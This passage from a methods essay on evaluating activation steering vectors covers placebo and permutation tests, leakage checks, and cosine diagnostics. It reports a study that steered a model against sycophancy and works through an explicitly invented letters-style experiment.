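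Letters in one correspondence share incidental features, so all the pairs from a correspondence should be swapped together or left alone together. With six build correspondences, this gives $2^6 = 64$ possible arrangements, including the real one. Alve likewise keeps all of a participant's records together. In his simulations, tests that treated the records as independent gave false positives 70 to 80% of the time.

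The other precaution concerns the judge's sample letters. If they come from the build set, the real vector will beat the placebos even if its only advantage is the postal complaints, because shuffling cancels most of those complaints. To detect leakage, the experimenter has to shuffle the labels before choosing the samples, so that the judge also sees a mixture of her letters and other people's. Steering should then barely raise the score, because there is no single writer to imitate. *PRAISE* (2026) gives the same rule for trained classifiers. Their performance on shuffled labels should be close to chance, and a much higher score may mean leakage or a mistake in the evaluation.

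Placebos can't show whether a score comes from the editor's semicolons or her style, because shuffling removes both contrasts. They also can't reveal a judge's mistake that raises only the real vector's score. For example, a random direction doesn't add dashes, so the real vector can outscore it even if the judge is wrong to reward dashes.

### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a placebo test of a steering vector in *STEERCHECK*. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a mean-difference vector, which shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 test items.

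They adjusted the strength of every vector, real or placebo, until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 over 16 tokens. They never used the behaviour score to choose a strength, which avoided the problem of choosing one for the placebos. Matching vectors by their effect on output is fairer than matching them by length, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

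The control tests compared the real vector with 320 vectors from each of three families: random directions, random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations varied most, and vectors computed from shuffled labels.

| Comparison vectors | Draws that matched or beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Cosines of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
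| Main directions of variation | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The p-values come from counting. If the real vector were just another draw from a family, it would be equally likely to take any of the 321 places in the ranking. The probability that no more than $k$ of the $B$ draws match or beat it is then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Four label-shuffled draws did, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156. The p-value for each of the other two families is 1/321, or 0.0031. Running three tests makes a false positive more likely, so Luo and colleagues applied Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it. The smallest becomes 3/321, or 0.0093. The second would be 0.0062, so it is raised to 0.0093, and the largest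 stays at 0.0156. Their threshold was 0.01, so the average effect passed against two families and failed against the label-shuffled vectors.

The 1 in the formula counts the real vector. Without it, the random family would give $p = 0$, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that no complete list of arrangements could produce that. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that leaving out the 1 is especially dangerous when also correcting for several tests. The formula also limits how small the p-value can be when there are few placebos. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048. Raj used 20 of each kind and treats the comparison as descriptive. Luo and colleagues' first attempt used 100 draws per family, so its corrected p-value could not have been below 3/101, or 0.030.

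#### Why random directions are easy to beat

In a space of $D$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a spread of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A spread of 0.014 corresponds to roughly 5,000 dimensions. All 320 random vectors were therefore almost at right angles to the real one, and the test showed only that the real vector did better than directions unrelated to it. Even so, the random vectors produced 26.5% of its effect on average.

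Label-shuffled vectors are different. Suppose every pair differed along exactly the same line. Reversing some of the pairs would make the average shorter, or flip it, but it would still lie on that line. Matching the effect on unrelated prompts would then restore its strength, and the "placebo" would be the real vector or its exact opposite. Real pairs differ in many directions, so the resemblance is only partial. Luo and colleagues estimate its size with a diagnostic they call $A$:

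$$A = \frac{\text{root mean square of } d_i \cdot u}{\text{root mean square of } \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two sides of pair $i$, and $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1. $A$ is the typical part of a pair's difference that lies along the real vector. It approximately predicts the spread of the cosines. In this case $A$ was 0.606, and the measured spread was 0.577. The number of pairs cancels out of the calculation, so collecting more pairs doesn't by itself reduce the resemblance. The spread was at least 0.44 across 21 combinations of data, model and layer.

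This resemblance matters because vectors only loosely aligned with the real one had much of its effect. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of it, and those near 0.7 produced 91%. The four label-shuffled vectors that beat the real one all had cosines above 0.8. They were nearly copies of it, so their better results are weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues still rightly keep the failed result, because high cosines don't by themselves invalidate the test. They recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines next to the p-value. An experimenter who has the letters can compute both without generating any text.

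Other structured directions can also outscore the target vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the target vector had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and between 0.612 and 0.665 for three structured comparison directions. In a Llama model, the target vector clearly outscored all four comparison directions.

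#### A mixed verdict

Luo and colleagues had also required the vector to do well on its worst items, as measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. The vector failed this test against all three families. The researchers don't know how often the test would detect a real effect of this kind, so they conclude only that the vector's specificity remains unproven.

They steered two models from English to French to show that a vector can pass the complete test, and the vectors passed in both models. A small departure from the test's assumptions could overturn these results. The shuffles also reversed exactly half the pairs in each block of 16, and Hemerik and Goeman repeat a warning that such balanced shuffles can make a test reject the null hypothesis too easily.

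In another check, the models answered factual questions after a user had stated either a wrong or a correct opinion. Steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user in all four combinations of model and measure. But in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vector may have made the models contradict users whether or not they were right.

Finally, three human raters read the models' free responses. Steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct users who were wrong, but did not help Qwen do so. Luo and colleagues also compared the raters' labels with those of a Gemma model, which had labelled many more responses. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights every category equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. The Gemma model scored 0.562, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance. It therefore failed the first control, and they rightly treated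 its 246,528 labels as exploratory.

The cosine analysis came after the results were known, and the relation between cosine and effect was observed for only one behaviour at one layer of one model. A style vector could behave differently.

### Two collections of letters

The following scores are invented. In one version of the letters experiment, the writer's letters and the comparison letters are all manuscripts. In the other, her letters come from the edited book with the semicolons, while the comparison letters come from archives. The judge is a model from an unrelated family. It scores from 0 to 1 and receives only the final letters, except where the table is marked otherwise. The decoys for the printed letters are by other writers the same editor published.

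| Measurement | Manuscripts | Printed edition |
|---|---|---|
| Her real letters | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Matched comparison letters | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Unsteered output | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Steered output | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Leakage from shared references | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Outputs with a phrase of five or more words from the build letters | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gain from steering, decoy references | 0.04 | 0.19 |
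| Her real letters minus unsteered output, decoy references | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Highest gain among 19 placebos | 0.07 | 0.06 |

By most of these measurements, the printed letters give the better result. The judge separates her letters from other people's more clearly, steering covers 52% of the distance instead of 50%, and leakage is negligible. The real vector also beats all 19 placebos in both versions, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

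The decoys show that most of the printed result is not specific to her. Steering raises the score by 0.24 against her letters and by 0.19 against letters by strangers whom the same editor published. With 20 prompts, the remaining 0.05 is too small to distinguish from noise. Her real letters also score far above unsteered text against the strangers' letters, so the judge's score mainly reflects the edition. A new judge might help, but the experimenter also needs to rebuild the vector, using letters from the editor's other books as the comparison texts. The experimenter will then need different decoys, because those letters will be part of the build set.

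With the manuscripts, steering raises the score by 0.22 against her letters and by 0.04 against the decoys. Her real letters score 0.08 higher than unsteered text against the decoys, so an imitation halfway between unsteered text and her letters should gain about 0.04. The result is consistent with steering toward her own style, but none of the five controls would catch an error that the judge makes only on text like this vector's output. Readers who know her letters would have to check for that.

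### What a report should state

A reader can check most experiments for circularity if the report gives these facts:

- how many exemplars built the vector, how many the evaluator saw at each stage, how many were in both groups, and whether the split kept texts from the same source together
- who or what wrote, chose or filtered the exemplars and comparison texts
- every setting the experimenter tried, including abandoned versions, with the prompts and the evaluator used to choose among them
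- whether the scoring prompts or final references influenced any decision before the final score
- every earlier step that used the final evaluator or a close relative of it
- the final evaluator's scores for real exemplars, comparison texts and unsteered output
- the gap between shared and disjoint references, the gain against decoys, and the number of placebos, with a note on whether each one repeated the strength search

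Such facts can change how a reader interprets a comparison. For example, Tran and colleagues' method trails TinyStyler on StyleCAV, but they disclose that TinyStyler uses embeddings trained with a related objective, both to guide its writing and to select its training examples. A reader can therefore give TinyStyler's lead less weight.
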